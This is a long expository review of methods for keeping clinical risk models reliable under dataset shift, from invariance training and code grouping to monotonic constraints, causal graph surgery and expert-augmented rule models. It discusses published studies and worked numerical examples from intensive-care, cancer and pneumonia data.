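Suppose one hospital has 9,000 patients and another has 1,000. Model A has an average error of 0.20 at the first and 0.50 at the second, while model B has 0.25 and 0.30. Ordinary training selects A because its overall error is lower (0.23 against 0.255), while worst-group training selects B because the higher of its two hospital errors is lower than A's (0.30 against 0.50).

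Invariant risk minimisation looks for patterns that have the same relation to the outcome in every group. Its usual form minimises

sum over g of [ R_g(f) + λ × (dR_g(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here w multiplies the model's predicted log-odds, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero in a group when no rescaling of the log-odds would improve the fit there. For a logistic model with the usual error measure, a derivative of zero in every group means a calibration slope of 1 in every group when the intercept is held at zero. If portable scanners are strongly associated with pneumonia at one hospital and weakly at another, the predictions of a model that relies on scanner type will tend to be too extreme at one hospital or not extreme enough at the other, and the penalty will discourage such a model.

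A third family of methods trains the network to represent patients from different groups similarly. Correlation alignment matches the means and covariances of the network's internal values across groups. Adversarial learning trains a second network to identify a patient's group from those values, and trains the first network to make this difficult. Neither method uses patients' outcomes to align the groups, so developers can also include unlabelled records from the hospital or period in which they plan to use the model.

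### A benchmark on intensive-care records

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested these methods on changes over time at one Boston hospital. They grouped intensive-care patients by period: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. Four hours after admission, neural networks predicted death in hospital within seven days, a further stay of more than three days, sepsis within seven days, and the start of invasive ventilation within 24 hours.

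They first measured the problem by training networks on data from 2008–2010 and testing them on later patients. AUC fell most for sepsis prediction, by 0.090 (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101) by 2017–2019. They then trained networks on data from 2008–2016 using worst-group training, invariant risk minimisation, correlation alignment, adversarial learning and a related matching method, and compared these networks with ones trained ordinarily on the same years. In some experiments the matching methods also used up to 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019.

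None of the methods clearly beat ordinary training. Some networks did significantly better and others significantly worse, with AUC differences between −0.003 and 0.050. Guo and colleagues call the differences small, although 0.050 is about as large as the biggest gain from adding the 2011–2016 data to ordinary training (0.049).

The sizes are easier to judge from their sepsis results for 100 typical patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis. The alert threshold is a predicted risk of 10%.

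| Training data | Method | Test period | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | Ordinary | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | Ordinary | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | Ordinary | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016 and 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019 | Adversarial | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | Ordinary | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Newer training data made more difference than the adversarial network. The network produced one fewer false alarm per 100 patients than ordinary training on the same labelled years.

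The methods may have failed partly because of how Guo and colleagues set each method's strength. They chose it using patients from 2014–2016, a period also in the training data, and this usually led to settings too weak to have much effect. A validation set that resembles the training data gives little reason to prefer a robust model, which is also the problem with held-out scores. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because stronger settings did not help either.

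The matching methods can also remove some of the information the network needs. If sepsis is more common in one period than another, its signs should be too, but these methods force the network's internal values to have the same distribution in both periods. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work that found these methods fail when the outcome rate changes or when the relation between predictors and outcome changes.

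The benchmark covers one hospital, so it does not directly test how well a model transfers to another. But Guo and colleagues note that earlier comparisons across different sources of clinical data also found no advantage over ordinary training.

More recently, *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) reported more favourable results for ExtraCare, a new method for adapting a model to a target population. One test used source data from hospitals in the US Northeast and South and target data from the West or Midwest. Another used source patients from 2012–2021 and target patients from later years. ExtraCare beat the competing methods on almost all tasks, but its developers ran the comparison, so independent tests would be more convincing.

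Developers can also start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general patterns from unlabelled records, and adapt it to a particular prediction. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* applies this approach to clinical predictions and reports better robustness to changes in the data over time.

Pretraining does not remove underspecification, though. The retinal networks all started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs, yet they still behaved differently from one another with a new camera. D'Amour and colleagues also found that the seed used to pretrain a language model affected how strongly the finished model relied on gender stereotypes. A foundation model trained on hospital records could similarly pass on recording habits to the models built from it.

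### Simple and flexible models

Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, regard it as a misconception that one should choose the simplest model because a flexible one has more ways to learn artefacts. Simplicity helps against overfitting, which is worst when there are few patients, but distribution shift is a different problem, which more patients from the same source will not remove.

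A simple model can even be more sensitive than a flexible one to a change in patients. When risk rises steeply only after age 70, as in the earlier example, a model with one coefficient for age fits well only at the ages most common in its training data. A flexible model can fit the change in slope if its training data include enough people both younger and older than 70.

Dockès and colleagues trained models to predict smoking status in 90,000 UK Biobank participants and tested them on 9,000 others, sometimes with a different age distribution. Gradient-boosted trees did better than a linear model with or without the shift in age. Giving more weight to training participants who resembled the test group helped the linear model but made the trees worse, because they already fitted both age groups well. Adjusting the predictors to remove the effect of age made predictions worse in every case.

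The result from Dockès and colleagues is good evidence against a general preference for simple models, but it covers only one kind of shift. They changed the age distribution, which is where flexibility should help most, and did not test models on data with a misleading artefact. A network given a whole X-ray can learn to recognise the scanner, while an equation based on age and blood pressure has no information about it. That advantage comes from the equation's limited inputs, so a flexible model restricted to the same inputs would share it.

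Simple models have failed in the other ways described so far. The 1,000 genetic models were linear, logistic regression learned the asthma pattern, and every type of kidney-injury model tested at veterans' hospitals came to overestimate risk. Shrinking coefficients towards zero, a common way to simplify a model, reduces overfitting, but Ploddi and colleagues note that it does not guarantee better performance in a new population. A more dependable advantage of a simple model is that people can read it and notice a strange rule.

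### Artefacts that every hospital shares

All the methods that compare hospitals or periods depend on the artefact varying between them. Suppose every hospital in the training data sends pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and 6% of these patients die at each hospital. A model that predicts 6% for them will pass leave-one-hospital-out validation. Worst-group training and the invariance penalty won't correct the prediction either, because it is accurate at every hospital. Invariance training might even favour asthma over a genuine sign of illness that hospitals measure in different ways. The prediction would still be dangerous to use when deciding whether to send a patient home.

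Collecting more datasets does not necessarily solve this. Dockès and colleagues point out that independent studies can have the same bias, for example if severely ill patients are hard to recruit everywhere.

Diagnosis coding is a real example of a practice shared across the training data. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* describes neural networks trained on patients up to the end of 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke. Their AUCs declined gradually and then fell rapidly between October and December 2015, when US records moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases. The training data all predated the change, so comparing hospitals or years within them could not have shown how the models would perform with the new codes, but someone who knew the change was coming could have tested for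 it.

Ploddi and colleagues divide the 18 papers in their review into data-driven and knowledge-driven methods. Data-driven methods include combining models from different databases and weighting patients to resemble a target population. Knowledge-driven methods start with a claim about what causes what, and so which relations should hold elsewhere. For example, an expert might exclude a hospital's watermark from a model that diagnoses covid-19 from images, because the mark shows where the patient was treated and has no effect on the disease. The expert can do this even if every image in the training data has the watermark. These methods rely on strong assumptions about causes, and the model may fail in a new population if the expert is wrong.

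## Building clinical knowledge into features and model form

Excluding a hospital's watermark from an image model only requires deleting an input, but most clinical knowledge is harder to use. A doctor may know that two entries in the record mean the same thing, or that a higher tumour stage never improves survival. This knowledge affects training only if someone uses it to change the model's inputs or the patterns the model is allowed to learn.

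### Grouping record items into clinical concepts

Hospital databases store each measurement under a code specific to the record software. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the source of the MIMIC intensive-care data, heart rate was item 211 until the hospital changed its software in 2008, when it became item 220045. A logistic model trained on the earlier records has a coefficient for item 211 but none for item 220045, so it treats heart rate as missing for every new patient after the change.

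Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, used expert knowledge to sort 181 of these codes into 68 clinical concepts. The expert supplies a list of codes that measure the same thing. The model's input for each concept is then

z = average of u_j(x_j) over the codes j in the group

where x_j is the value recorded under code j and u_j converts it to a common unit. For example, the glucose concept combines finger-prick, serum and whole-blood readings.

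They tested this on 21,877 intensive-care stays, using the first 24 hours of data to predict death in the unit. For each year from 2003, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year's patients. In the table, the largest fall is the drop in AUC from the first test year to the worst later year. LSTM and GRU-D are recurrent neural networks, and GRU-D has a built-in way to handle missing values.

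| Model | Average AUC, raw codes | Average AUC, grouped | Largest fall, raw codes | Largest fall, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping removed about four-fifths of the random forest's largest fall in performance but only two-fifths of the LSTM's. Yearly retraining was a poor substitute for grouping, because most models that used raw codes did not recover quickly after 2008, although GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new data.

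Automatic methods also did worse than the experts' list. Compressing the raw data into 68 statistical components gave lower AUCs than using the raw data directly. Software that matched codes by their text descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models.

Testing on randomly held-out patients would have hidden most of the problem. When Nestor and colleagues ignored dates and split the patients at random, the random forest using raw codes had an AUC of 0.82, compared with an average of 0.76 when they tested it on later years. With grouped data, the AUCs were 0.86 and 0.85.

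The main drawback is that someone has to make the list by hand for each record system. *MIMIC-Extract* (2019), a tool for preparing the same Boston data, includes such a grouping, but a hospital with different software would need its own.

Grouping corrects for a change of codes but not for a change in staff habits. The grouped data still included whether staff had measured each concept in a given hour, so a model could learn from a doctor's decision to order a test. In 2004, one blood-pressure item suddenly began to appear much more often in the records, and grouping codes cannot correct for that. The method also assumes that the grouped readings are interchangeable. If finger-prick readings run higher than laboratory ones, the average will depend on which test the staff prefer.

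### Monotonic constraints

Clinicians often know the direction of an effect even when they cannot put a number on it. A model is monotonically decreasing in a feature if raising that feature, with everything else fixed, never raises the prediction:

f(b, other features) ≤ f(a, other features) whenever b > a

Requiring that the prediction never rise as a feature increases restricts only the sign of one coefficient in logistic regression. In boosted trees, the training algorithm rejects any split that would give a higher prediction to the side with higher values of the feature, and it limits later splits so that they cannot reverse the order. The model's prediction is the sum of its trees, so it satisfies the constraint because every tree does.

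In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tried this on data from 85,432 patients in a US cancer registry. All were diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 or 2005 and had surgery or radiotherapy. The models used 23 features to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% of patients were.

Five clinicians answered a survey about how an increase in a feature would affect survival if nothing else changed. The researchers then discussed with their main clinical collaborator the features on which most of the clinicians agreed. They settled on nine features for which an increase should never raise predicted survival: age, other illnesses, four measures of cancer stage, PSA level (a blood marker for prostate cancer), and two Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the cancer cells look.

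They then trained boosted trees with and without these constraints. When trained on 68,345 patients, both models had an AUC of 0.77 on 17,087 held-out patients, but they had learned different patterns. In the unconstrained model, average predicted survival moved up and down as tumour stage, PSA or the secondary Gleason pattern increased, even at values with many training patients.

Vallon and colleagues tested whether the amount of data mattered by repeating the comparison at 18 training-set sizes between 100 and 8,000 patients, with 300 random training sets at each size. The constrained model performed better with 100 or 200 patients, but the two models showed no visible difference in performance at larger sizes. The gap between their predictions shrank as the training set grew, but it levelled off above zero. This fits with underspecification, and it let the developers choose a model that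 agreed with clinicians without losing measurable performance.

Reversing all nine constraints, so that a higher stage could never lower predicted survival, made the model significantly worse at every training size. The clinicians' constraints therefore did not harm performance, because they largely matched the data.

If the training data contain a strong artefact, a correct constraint will contradict the data and can lower the held-out score, as the reversed constraints did. Suppose a logistic model of pneumonia deaths is not allowed to give asthma a negative coefficient. A negative coefficient would fit the data better, so training will set it to zero, the nearest permitted value. Asthma then has no direct effect on the predicted risk, when it should raise it. The model may also learn the misleading pattern from another variable, such as a prescription for an inhaler.

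The nine constraints also left 14 features unconstrained, including treatment type, hospital type and insurance status, which are more likely than tumour stage to reflect local practice. Tumour stage was missing for 30% of patients, and a rule about the order of recorded stages does not constrain predictions for these patients. Many other clinical measurements have no single direction to enforce because both high and low values can be dangerous, as with blood pressure.

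The study did not test whether performance carried over to another population. The training and test patients came from a random split of one registry and were diagnosed over the same two years. The results therefore provide no evidence that a model with clinically sensible curves holds up better elsewhere, though this is plausible.

### Whether clinicians could tell the two models apart

Vallon and colleagues also had six clinicians compare the constrained and unconstrained models on 216 patients, 36 per clinician. For each patient, the clinician saw one bar chart per model, showing the five features that contributed most to its prediction, and chose the chart that seemed to show the better prediction. The clinicians did not know how the models differed. The researchers trained each model on 400 patients, a sample size at which the two types performed similarly, and picked pairs of models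 whose explanations differed a lot.

The more the two explanations differed for a patient, the more likely clinicians were to choose the constrained model. The log-odds of choosing it rose by 0.29 per unit of difference (p = 0.031), or about a third in odds. Vallon and colleagues take this as early evidence that developers could use clinicians' preferences to improve risk models, much as chatbot developers train models on people's preferences between answers.

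That seems optimistic, because clinicians chose the constrained model only 47.7% of the time overall (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), no better than chance. If they favoured it more as the difference between the models grew, they must have mostly preferred the unconstrained model when the two were similar. They were also no more confident when they chose the constrained model.

The charts may be part of the reason. A bar shows how much a patient's actual PSA level contributed to the prediction, but not how the prediction would change if the level were higher. A clinician would need to see the whole curve of predicted survival against PSA to notice that it rises.

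### Additive models that clinicians can edit

Generalised additive models make those curves visible. They have the form

log-odds = β₀ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each f_i is a curve that shows how one feature changes the log-odds, and each f_ij does the same for a pair of features. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms. An explainable boosting machine learns the curves with boosted trees, so they can take almost any shape. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues trained on pneumonia patients also belongs to this family.

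The clinician decides which curves are believable. Deleting a curve sets its contribution to zero for every patient and leaves the other curves unchanged. Suppose the model predicts a 6% risk of death for a pneumonia patient with asthma, and the asthma term contributes −0.9 to her log-odds. Deleting the term multiplies her odds by e^0.9, or about 2.5, which raises her predicted risk to 14%.

If her true risk at home is 20%, a prediction of 14% is still too low. The clinician could instead reshape the term, and a value of +0.47 would give the correct prediction. But choosing that value requires knowing the true risk, which the training data do not contain. Reshaping is easier when the fault is a gap in the data, such as the missing normal heart rates in Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, because a clinician could draw a sensible curve across the gap.

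Editing a finished model has an advantage over removing the asthma column and retraining, because retraining allows related features to absorb the misleading pattern. The advantage is only partial, because if asthma and inhaler prescriptions usually occur together, the original training may already have split the pattern between their two curves. An interaction term for asthma and age could also contain some of it, and the clinician would have to find and delete each part.

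In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) used this approach at the University Hospital in Münster, Germany. They used 15,589 stays to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Their data had 1,423 features, too many to inspect, so they first selected the 80 most useful single-feature curves. Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed on reasons to exclude a curve, then went through the curves together and removed the problematic ones. The final model used 67 features.

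They tested the models on patients from the most recent years:

| Model | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, all 1,423 features | 0.652 | 0.151 |
| Additive, 80 curves | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| Additive, after inspection | 0.680 | 0.119 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.665 | 0.123 |

These figures are imprecise, with standard deviations of roughly 0.02 to 0.04 across five training periods. The inspected model performed about as well as the boosted trees, and inspection did not appear to reduce the AUC. The precision-recall figures fell at each step, which could reflect a small real decline or chance.

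Hegselmann and colleagues also report an external validation on intensive-care patients in Boston, where the additive model had an AUC of 0.760 and the boosted trees 0.772. They retrained both models on the Boston data first, so the result shows that the modelling method can work at a second hospital, but not whether the physicians' edits made the Münster model more robust.

Additive models suit data with a moderate number of meaningful columns. They cannot take a series of measurements directly, so the Münster team summarised each series by its median, spread, minimum, maximum and trend over three time windows. That makes 15 features per series, so a doctor who distrusts how the model uses heart rate may have to check several curves.

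### Choosing predictors with a causal diagram

A causal diagram can record knowledge about how features are related to each other, which a curve for each feature cannot express. The clinician draws an arrow from each cause to its effects and marks the relationships that probably differ between hospitals.

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) gives the example of diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking causes lung cancer, and doctors often prescribe aspirin to smokers because smoking also causes heart disease, but the data do not record who smokes. The effects of cancer and aspirin on chest pain should be the same at every hospital. Prescribing habits vary between hospitals, so a clinician marks the link from smoking to aspirin as unstable in the causal diagram.

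Write T for lung cancer, A for aspirin and C for chest pain. If the diagram is right, a model that uses both predictors estimates

P(T | A, C) ∝ P(T) × P(A | T) × P(C | T, A)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle factor depends on prescribing, so the model's predictions will be wrong at a hospital with different habits. Dropping aspirin from the model does not solve this. Chest pain is less common where more patients take aspirin, so the meaning of chest pain also depends on prescribing. The only stable choice of predictors is none at all, which gives every patient the average risk.

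Subbaswamy and colleagues avoid this with a method they call graph surgery, which removes the unstable factor and keeps the others:

P(T) × P(C | T, A), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

The model still takes aspirin into account when interpreting chest pain, but no longer treats aspirin as a clue that the patient smokes.

Suppose that 10% of patients have lung cancer. Among those taking aspirin, 40% of patients with cancer have chest pain, against 5% of patients without it. For a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain, graph surgery multiplies the starting odds of 0.111 by 8, which gives a risk of 47%. Now suppose that aspirin use is twice as common among patients with cancer at the training hospital, and half as common among them at a new hospital:

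| Hospital | Correct risk | Ordinary model | Graph surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 64% | 64% | 47% |
| New hospital | 31% | 64% | 47% |

Graph surgery is less accurate at the training hospital because it leaves out information that is useful there, but its error at the new hospital is half as large. In simulations by Subbaswamy and colleagues, ordinary regression was likewise more accurate when conditions were close to those in training, but its errors grew quickly as conditions moved away from them. Their only test on real data used bicycle rentals, where graph surgery had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight test seasons and the highest in two.

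A related method has been tried on patients. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, worked with a domain expert to draw a diagram for detecting sepsis from INR, a measure of blood clotting. Sepsis affects INR, but so do age, chronic conditions and treatments such as anticoagulants. The method removes treatment as a predictor and replaces the measured INR with an estimate of what it would be without these other influences:

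adjusted INR = INR − estimated effects of treatment, chronic conditions and age

The researchers used records from 27,633 patients, 388 of whom had the type of sepsis under study. To create an artefact, they removed 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data, which made treatment look like a sign of sepsis. On test data with the same artefact, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.45 for an ordinary model and 0.38 for the adjusted one. On test data without the artefact, it fell to 0.24 for the ordinary model and 0.30 for the adjusted one.

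This is good evidence that the method can work when the diagram is right, but much weaker evidence that a clinician's diagram will be right, because Subbaswamy and Saria had created the artefact themselves and included it in the diagram. The adjustment also assumes that the influences on INR add together without interacting. In a separate simulation, when the adjusted values were inaccurate enough, the method did worse at the new hospital than a model that kept the unstable predictors.

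### When the diagram is wrong

The lung cancer example shows how easily a diagram can omit something. Smoking causes heart disease, and heart disease can cause chest pain, so smokers may have more chest pain even without cancer. The diagram has no arrow for this. If the arrow belongs there, and K stands for smoking, the factor that graph surgery keeps is really an average over smokers and non-smokers:

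P(C | T, A) = Σ P(C | T, A, K) × P(K | T, A), summed over both values of K

The last term is the proportion of smokers (or non-smokers) among patients with the same cancer status and aspirin use. This proportion depends on who gets aspirin, so the factor assumed to be stable changes with prescribing habits.

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns only stable predictors, but the proof assumes that the diagram is correct. Data from the training hospital cannot confirm this, because prescribing there follows one policy and the error appears only under another. Choosing predictors because they cause the disease does not avoid the problem either, as the earlier example of age and unrecorded smoking showed.

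### Penalising predictors that do not look causal

Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-CaRe*, discourage the use of non-causal predictors without banning them. Training minimises

prediction error + λ × average over patients of Σ (1 − A_j) × |x_j × ∂f/∂x_j|

Here A_j is 1 if feature j counts as a robust predictor and 0 otherwise. The expression between the bars estimates how much the feature contributed to a patient's prediction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, and a very large λ makes the model rely almost entirely on features with A_j = 1.

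A clinician could fill in the values of A_j, but Bhasker and colleagues use an algorithm that infers them from the training data. It approves likely causes of the outcome and features that share a hidden cause with it. The second rule is risky because, in the lung cancer example, aspirin and cancer share smoking as a hidden cause, so the algorithm would approve aspirin if it correctly identified that relationship.

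The main test used simulated patients with two causes of the outcome, a symptom, a noise variable and an artefact that predicted the outcome only in the training data. The score was F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and is 1 for a perfect model. An ordinary neural network scored 0.99 on training data and 0.81 on test data. With the penalty, it scored 0.89 and 0.81, so the gap narrowed only because the training score fell. Two networks with standard protections against overfitting scored slightly lower on test data, at 0.76 and 0.78.

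The penalty probably did not help more because it discouraged use of the symptom as well as the artefact. It did so because the symptom is an effect of the outcome, even though the symptom was equally informative in training and test data. The simulation's settings imply that a rule using only the symptom would be right for about 98% of test patients. A doctor asked which features to trust would be unlikely to reject a reliable symptom just because it comes after the disease.

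The other two tests did not involve a change of population, and neither shows that the penalty makes a model more robust. The first used 100 simulated records to predict high blood pressure. The network had an F1 of 0.56 with a strong penalty and 0.67 with a weak one, compared with 0.70 for a network with standard protections. The second used data from 500 real patients to predict death in hospital, and the penalised network was competitive in cross-validation.

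### Whether causal predictors transfer better

The broadest test of causal predictors is *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). It covered 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education and other fields, each with data from several populations, and compared models that used only causes of the outcome with models that used every available feature. In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature were more accurate in both the original and the new populations. They also lost no more accuracy in the new populations than the causal models did. Training methods based on causality did no better than ordinary training on the causal features.

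*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the relation between several of the causal features and the outcome changed between populations. Causal selection assumes that this relation is stable, which was false for those features, and Nastl and Hardt had not checked it before including them. The reply adds that some non-causal features were stable, which gave the larger models an advantage.

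This is a fair explanation of the result, but it does not make causal selection much easier to use. A developer with data from one hospital cannot check which relations will change elsewhere, and has to rely on a clinician's judgement about each one. The result is weaker evidence against graph surgery than against causal selection, because graph surgery can keep an effect of the disease, such as chest pain, if the diagram marks its relation to the disease as stable. This difference is especially important for diagnostic models, since a model restricted to causes would have to ignore the patient's symptoms.

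## Asking clinicians to judge a model's rules

A clinician who draws a causal diagram has to think of everything that matters before seeing what the model has learned. Reacting to specific patterns the model has found may be easier. Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, studied 214 patients who recorded their symptoms in a smartphone app and had 54 unplanned consultations or hospital admissions. An expert listed combinations of symptoms that ought to precede such events, such as fever with fatigue, joint pain and cough. The listed combinations identified none of the events. Rules an algorithm learned from the data had a sensitivity of 19%, but only 5% of their alerts were correct. Two oncologists understood the learned rules and could suggest improvements, such as tightening a condition.

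One expert's list is weak evidence that clinicians can't write good rules, but earlier experience supports the same conclusion. The "expert systems" popular in the 1980s relied on specialists to write every if-then rule by hand, and the rule sets were usually incomplete and performed poorly. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes a method, EAML, in which an algorithm writes the rules and clinicians judge them.

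### How the method works

EAML has seven steps:

1. Train gradient-boosted trees on the patient data, keeping each tree small.
2. Turn each path through a tree into a rule. One path might become "age over 75, systolic blood pressure under 80 and coma score under 10". Every patient either matches a rule or does not.
3. Fit a sparse logistic regression that uses the rules as its predictors. "Sparse" means that most coefficients end up at exactly zero, which removes those rules.
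4. Show clinicians the patients who match each remaining rule, described by the typical value and range of each variable in the rule, next to the same figures for all patients. Without seeing the outcomes, the clinicians rate the subgroup's risk on a five-point scale from much lower to much higher than average.
5. Rank the rules by the clinicians' average rating, and rank them again by how often the outcome occurred in each subgroup.
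6. Subtract the clinicians' rank from the data's rank.
7. Refit the model, giving less influence to rules with a large difference.

The first three steps are an existing method called RuleFit. If r_k is 1 for patients who match rule k and 0 for everyone else, the model is

log-odds = c₀ + c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + c_K r_K

and the sparse regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

prediction error + λ × (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_K|)

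A larger λ sets more coefficients to zero.

The last step has two versions. Hard EAML drops every rule whose rank difference exceeds some limit and refits the others. Soft EAML keeps all the rules but shrinks the coefficients of disputed ones. It minimises

prediction error + λ × Σ (|d_k| / s_k) × c_k²

Here d_k is the rank difference for rule k, and s_k is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings. Dividing by s_k makes the penalty larger when the clinicians agree with one another, because their disagreement with the data is then less likely to be noise.

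A rule from Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, shows the arithmetic. They used EAML to predict when children on a ventilator could have their breathing tube removed (extubation). One of their 46 rules picked out lightly sedated children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours and whom staff had not recorded as ineligible for a breathing test. In the training data this subgroup had the lowest chance of successful extubation, so its data rank was 1. The clinicians thought its chances were good and ranked it 43rd. The standard deviation of their ratings was 0.65, which gives

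(1 − 43) / 0.65 = −64.6

The published figure is −65.1 because it uses the unrounded standard deviation. Soft EAML ignores the sign, so the rule's penalty weight is about 65.

Agreement between clinicians can affect a rule's weight more than the size of the gap does. Another rule ranked 11th in the data and 33rd according to the clinicians, a gap of 22 places, but the standard deviation among clinicians was 1.06, so its weight was only 21. A third rule had a smaller gap of 15 places but a higher weight of 37, because its standard deviation was only 0.41.

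A larger weight shrinks a coefficient more. Suppose the data alone would set a coefficient c to 1, and the prediction error grows as (c − 1)². Adding a penalty of λwc², where w is the weight, moves the best value of c to 1 / (1 + λw). With λ at 0.01, c becomes 0.61 for a weight of 65 and 0.83 for a weight of 21.

In their experiments, Gennatas and colleagues used a more cautious soft version that penalises each squared coefficient by λ × (1 + γ|d_k| / (s_k + 4s_max)), where s_max is the largest standard deviation for any rule and γ controls the extra penalty for disputed rules. The denominator lies between four and five times s_max, so differences in agreement can change the extra penalty by at most 20%.

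Both versions share some weaknesses. Ranks don't show the size of a difference, so if many subgroups have similar death rates, a gap of 20 places may correspond to a trivial difference in risk. Clinicians also judge a subgroup's overall risk, whereas EAML shrinks a rule's coefficient, which measures what the rule adds once the model has taken the other rules into account. A subgroup can be at high risk and still have a negative coefficient, because overlapping rules already predict a risk that is too high.

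### Two faults in a well-known dataset

Gennatas and colleagues developed EAML on 24,508 intensive-care cases from 2001 to 2008 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A change of software at the same hospital disrupted the models that Nestor and colleagues studied. Gennatas and colleagues predicted death in hospital from 17 variables used in common intensive-care scores, taking the worst value of each from the first 24 hours. RuleFit kept 126 of about 2,000 rules.

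Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco rated all 126 rules, taking 41 minutes each on average, or about 20 seconds per rule. Reviewing thousands of individual cases would take far longer. Their ratings were sensible overall. When the researchers sorted the rules into five groups by average rating, the death rate rose from each group to the next.

The researchers then looked closely at the 12 most disputed rules. The clinicians had rated the risk higher than it was in the data for six of them, and lower for the other six. By examining these rules, the researchers found two faults in the data.

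One fault concerned the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. The clinicians ranked one subgroup with very low coma scores 43 places higher for risk than it ranked in the data. Staff can't properly assess responsiveness in patients with a breathing tube, and the database gave these patients the lowest possible score. A very low score therefore meant that the patient either was deeply unresponsive or had a breathing tube. The database's maintainers confirmed this.

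Of 1,236 patients who had a coma score below 8 and were not intubated, 28% died, compared with 19% of 6,493 intubated patients. The death rate for the two groups combined is about 20%, because far more patients were intubated. A model trained on the combined group would underestimate the risk for an unresponsive patient at a hospital that recorded coma scores differently.

The other fault concerned the oxygen ratio, the oxygen level in arterial blood divided by the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A high ratio normally means the lungs are working well, so the clinicians rated subgroups with high ratios as low-risk. The death rate in these subgroups was higher than they expected.

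The explanation lies in how the researchers handled missing values. They filled in the average ratio, 332.6, for the 54% of patients who had no measurement. One disputed rule required a ratio above 336.67, just over that average, so only patients with a measured ratio could meet it, and about 60% of measured patients were intubated. Among patients above the cut-off, 13% of those intubated died, compared with 4.6% of the others. The clinicians were right about how a high ratio relates to risk in patients who are not intubated, but in the model a high ratio was partly a sign of intubation.

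A developer could easily miss this artefact. The data had no column for intubation, so nobody could have excluded it in advance, and the oxygen ratio is a reasonable clinical predictor. The ratio was the most important variable in both the model of death and the model of the clinicians' own ratings, but for different reasons. Gennatas and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan with pointing out that replacing missing values with the average could mislead models in this way. They also found that the other variables could predict intubation with 97% accuracy, so removing the oxygen ratio alone might not have removed the pattern.

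Once the faults are known, correcting the coma scores and adding intubation as a predictor would be a more direct remedy than penalising rules. EAML is then mainly useful for showing where to look for faults. It would probably also have flagged the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, since doctors would have rated patients with asthma as high-risk.

### Recoded records and later patients

Gennatas and colleagues also tested whether dropping disputed rules makes a model more robust. They trained models on 70% of the 2001–2008 cases, removed rules in order of disagreement, and tested the results on three sets of data:

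| Test data | What differed from the training data | Effect of dropping the most disputed rules |
|---|---|---|
| The other 30% of the 2001–2008 cases | Nothing systematic | AUC fell |
| The 2001–2008 cases after the database team recoded them | Values of the predictors | AUC rose |
| New patients from 2008–2012 | Patients, treatment and record software | AUC rose |

In the recoded data, the patients and their outcomes were the same, but the database team had rebuilt many variables from the raw records. This changed the distribution of heart rate, for example. An improvement on these data therefore means that the agreed rules depended less on how the database happened to represent each measurement. It is little evidence of better performance on new patients, because most of the people in this test were also in the training data.

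Testing on the later patients is more realistic, but the results are harder to interpret because better performance could reflect robustness to the new record software, new treatments or different patients. These patients all came from one hospital, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would transfer to another.

Keeping only agreed rules also seemed to reduce the amount of data needed. Models using only the two groups of rules with the most agreement reached their best performance on the new version of the database with about 400 training patients, while models with every rule needed about 800. With 6,400 patients, the models with fewer rules still had a significantly higher AUC (p = 0.001). The advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested on the new version, as one would expect if it came from avoiding patterns that had changed.

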